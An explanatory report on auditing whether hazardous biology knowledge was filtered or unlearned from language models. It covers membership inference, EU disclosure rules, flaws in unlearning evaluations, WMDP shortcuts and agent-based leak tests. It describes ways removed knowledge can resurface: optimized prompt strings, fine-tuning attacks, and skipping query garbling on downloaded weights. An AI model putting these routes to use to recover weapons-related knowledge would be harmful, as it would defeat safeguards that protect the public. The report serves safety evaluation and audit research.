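Without a developer's help, an outsider can try membership inference, estimating from a model's predictions whether it trained on a particular document. Models tend to predict text slightly better if they have seen it, but some text is easy to predict even if they haven't. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) concludes that under rigorous conditions, existing methods do no better than random guessing on pretraining data, although they work much better on fine-tuning data. Many earlier successes came from comparing older documents with newer ones, and Banaei and colleagues cite a study in which simple programs that didn't use the model at all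 outperformed the published methods.

Banaei and colleagues ran a much fairer test. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's training. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data without those documents. Comparing the two models shows what including a document changed, but a real auditor would not have such a precise comparison.

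Even with it, the main method could rarely identify a document that the model had seen once. It ranked a used document above an unused one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unused documents, it caught 3.8% of the used ones. A more elaborate score with a separate threshold for each kind of source raised this to 31.4%.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 hazardous papers, of which a filter missed 100. With a 3.8% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the auditor should expect to flag about four papers that the model trained on and nine that it didn't.

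Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs when the comparison was a separate run of the same training recipe, and 87 when it was a checkpoint from before the last stage. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, also test documents as a set, which lets them control the rate of false identifications. An auditor could use methods like these to check whether a filter had missed an entire category, such as one journal's papers.

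The auditor would still need similar documents that the model had definitely not seen, and ideally a closely related model for comparison. Developers that publish such related models often publish their training data too, in which case searching the data is simpler and more reliable.

A model trained on a lot of permitted biology could also look as if it had read forbidden papers, because training on related text can make those papers easier to predict. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted became easier to predict, and this improvement was almost twice the extra improvement from inserting a particular paper. Failing to find a trace is also weak evidence that the developer left a document out, because traces fade. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the last training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage.

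### What European law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, developers list their main sources of data and most heavily used web domains, give a rough indication of the amount of data, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. Most published biology is legal, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning a filter for weapons-related material.

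Such a summary would not reveal a poor filter, because a website that hosts scientific papers would appear on the list of domains whether the filter had removed all of its hazardous papers or none.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to developers of the most capable models, lists filtering training data as a possible safeguard and requires signatories to describe their safeguards in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report could reveal a poor filter if it included the filter's error rates and the evidence for them. But the Code doesn't specify how to measure what a filter missed, and companies don't have to publish the full report.

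### Why failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one

Testing a model's knowledge doesn't require access to its training data. If a model correctly answers a difficult question in its own words, it almost certainly has the knowledge. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it is withholding the answer, that the question was badly worded, or that unlearning damaged its ability to write. A removal test therefore gives strong evidence when it finds the knowledge, but only weak evidence of removal when it doesn't.

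Researchers try to make a passed test more convincing by attacking the model before testing it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack can supply the knowledge it is meant to uncover, so a failed test after an attack does not always show that the knowledge was still in the model.

They showed this with TOFU, a popular benchmark about invented authors. They took a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the answers, and fine-tuned it on questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy then improved significantly on questions about the others, although each author's details were supposed to be independent. The questions evidently shared patterns. Someone who ran the same test on an unlearned model might have concluded that it still remembered the authors.

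Prompts can add information too. One common attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, while specifying the correct answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model on the benchmark's answers and used it to find an attack string. When they put that string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

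The capacity estimate shows only that a string could contain the answers. The researchers used seven questions to find their string, so it is unlikely to have contained hundreds of facts. It may instead have led the model to use clues in the answer options, which help a great deal on this benchmark. Either way, a higher score after the attack wouldn't prove that an unlearned model had kept its knowledge.

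The format of the test also changes the result. After one attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when researchers took the letter, A to D, to which it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they had it write its answers. Fan and colleagues report that seven of the twelve unlearning methods they compared had previously been tested on WMDP, with removal measured by multiple-choice questions in every case.

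Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and reporting how much information a test gives the model, and testing the same knowledge in several formats. They also suggest looking for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a particular text. If the prompt is much shorter than the text, the model has probably memorised the text, which would mean unlearning has failed. Even if no short prompt works, the model may still know the facts without remembering the wording.

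Researchers can also run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. If both models improve equally, the attack probably taught them the material rather than recovering knowledge that unlearning had left behind. Deeb and Roger avoided much of this problem by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another, but TOFU shows that seemingly independent facts may be related. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could serve as the comparison for biology, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using them to study unlearning.

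With a closed model, an outsider also has to trust that the company tested the version it claims to have tested. Liang and colleagues propose that the company first lock in its weights with a cryptographic commitment, so that it can't adjust the model after seeing the test questions. The auditor then chooses the questions, and the company proves how that exact model scored without revealing the weights. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method doesn't make a low score better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

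### How guessing distorts WMDP scores

A standard test such as the WMDP biology questions can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the answer options. At least one of these models was trained on data from before WMDP came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

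Dropping the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly changes the scores considerably:

| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |

The strong filter looks slightly better than the weak one on the full set of questions but worse on the corrected set, where the difference is too small to mean much.

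Dropping the guessable questions may also remove some evidence of knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on these questions by 24 points, which would be surprising if models answered them with test-taking tricks alone. Some are probably guessable because a model that knows biology can recognise the only true statement among the options.

The researchers' other test hides the list of options and uses 1,076 questions. They excluded the remaining 197, such as those with the answer "Both A and C", because they make no sense without the full list. They also adjusted each answer's probability for its length, so that an answer would not score higher just for being short.

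Shortcuts also affect how to interpret a low score after unlearning. The strongly filtered model had seen little of the hazardous text but still scored 39.9% on the full set, presumably in part by exploiting the answer options. An unlearned model of similar general ability that had lost the same knowledge should score about as well. If it scores 25%, unlearning has probably disrupted how it chooses answers, and the score is weak evidence about whether the knowledge is still there. Researchers have usually aimed for 25%, so they may have been rewarding the wrong result.

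### Unlearned models working as agents

Most tests ask a model one question and check its answer. Companies increasingly run models as agents, which work over several steps, reasoning in writing, calling tools such as databases and search engines, and reading the results. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearned models run this way reveal invented personal details, such as dates of birth. For each query, the researchers looked for the detail in the agent's answer, its written reasoning, what it sent to tools, what the tools and searches returned, and a separately requested summary.

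Checking only the final answer missed most leaks. When the researchers put secrets into the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and applied no unlearning, the secret appeared in the answer to 15% of queries. Counting leaks in the summary as well raised this to 68%. In another experiment, where the secrets were in a database, filtering the agent's reasoning reduced the share of answers that contained them from 83% to 46%. The agent still exposed secrets in about 86% of queries overall, because they remained in the database results.

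K-Bench also tested twenty published unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. None was shown to remove the secrets from the weights. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent broke down on at least half the queries, often by failing to use the required format. Some of these failures come from the models themselves, since the 8-billion-weight model already broke down on about half the queries before unlearning. The best-scoring method was different for each model, so a method's result on one model is a poor predictor of its result on another.

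A broken agent can appear to have forgotten information it still holds. One simple method trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. On the 8-billion-weight model, the resulting agent revealed very few secrets, but it broke down in 98% of runs. Given four options for each secret, it picked the right one 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained without the secrets.

The most successful approach garbled sensitive questions before they reached the model. The secrets stayed in the weights, so someone running a downloaded model could skip the garbling. The researchers also gave the approach a perfect list of which questions to garble.

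Yu and colleagues stress that they ran the methods under shared conditions, so their results don't refute what the methods' developers found on their own benchmarks. A date of birth is also much simpler than knowledge of virology. The secrets entered the weights through fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as Deeb and Roger found for two of their three methods. If so, hazardous biology would probably be harder to remove.

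### Auditing a filter and auditing an unlearned model

A developer that filters its data can keep a record of the filter, the documents it removed and the documents it kept. An auditor could have specialists read a random sample of the kept documents. If the specialists find nothing hazardous in *n* documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that the hazardous share of the kept documents is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

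The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept about 375 million web documents. If specialists read a random sample of 10,000 and found nothing hazardous, the hazardous share could still be almost 0.03%, or about 113,000 documents. They would find more of the filter's mistakes by concentrating on documents that it nearly removed, but this wouldn't help them find documents that describe hazardous methods in words the filter doesn't detect.

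No developer of a leading commercial model appears to have published an audit of this kind.

Unlearning also leaves a record. A developer can show an auditor the forget set and the code, and the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the procedure. This record is less useful than a filtering record because the leading unlearning methods often leave hazardous knowledge in place even when developers run them correctly. The auditor therefore has to rely on tests of what the model does. Filtered models can go through the same tests, so filtering gives the auditor a useful record as well as test results, unless the developer keeps its data and filter secret.

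Checking either method thoroughly requires the hazardous material. Specialists need to know what dangerous documents contain to tell whether a filter missed any, and they need to ask a model about a dangerous fact to tell whether the model has lost it. Publishing a list of removed documents would also show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their data because they filtered proxy knowledge. Secrecy law makes checking harder still for nuclear weapons.

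Cryptography doesn't remove this difficulty. In Liang and colleagues' system, the auditor has to send the company the questions, so the system hides only the weights.

A small group of vetted auditors could examine the material privately and publish only their conclusions. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for training records. The checks would run on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would hand over fingerprints of its data and weights, and the full versions would never leave those computers.
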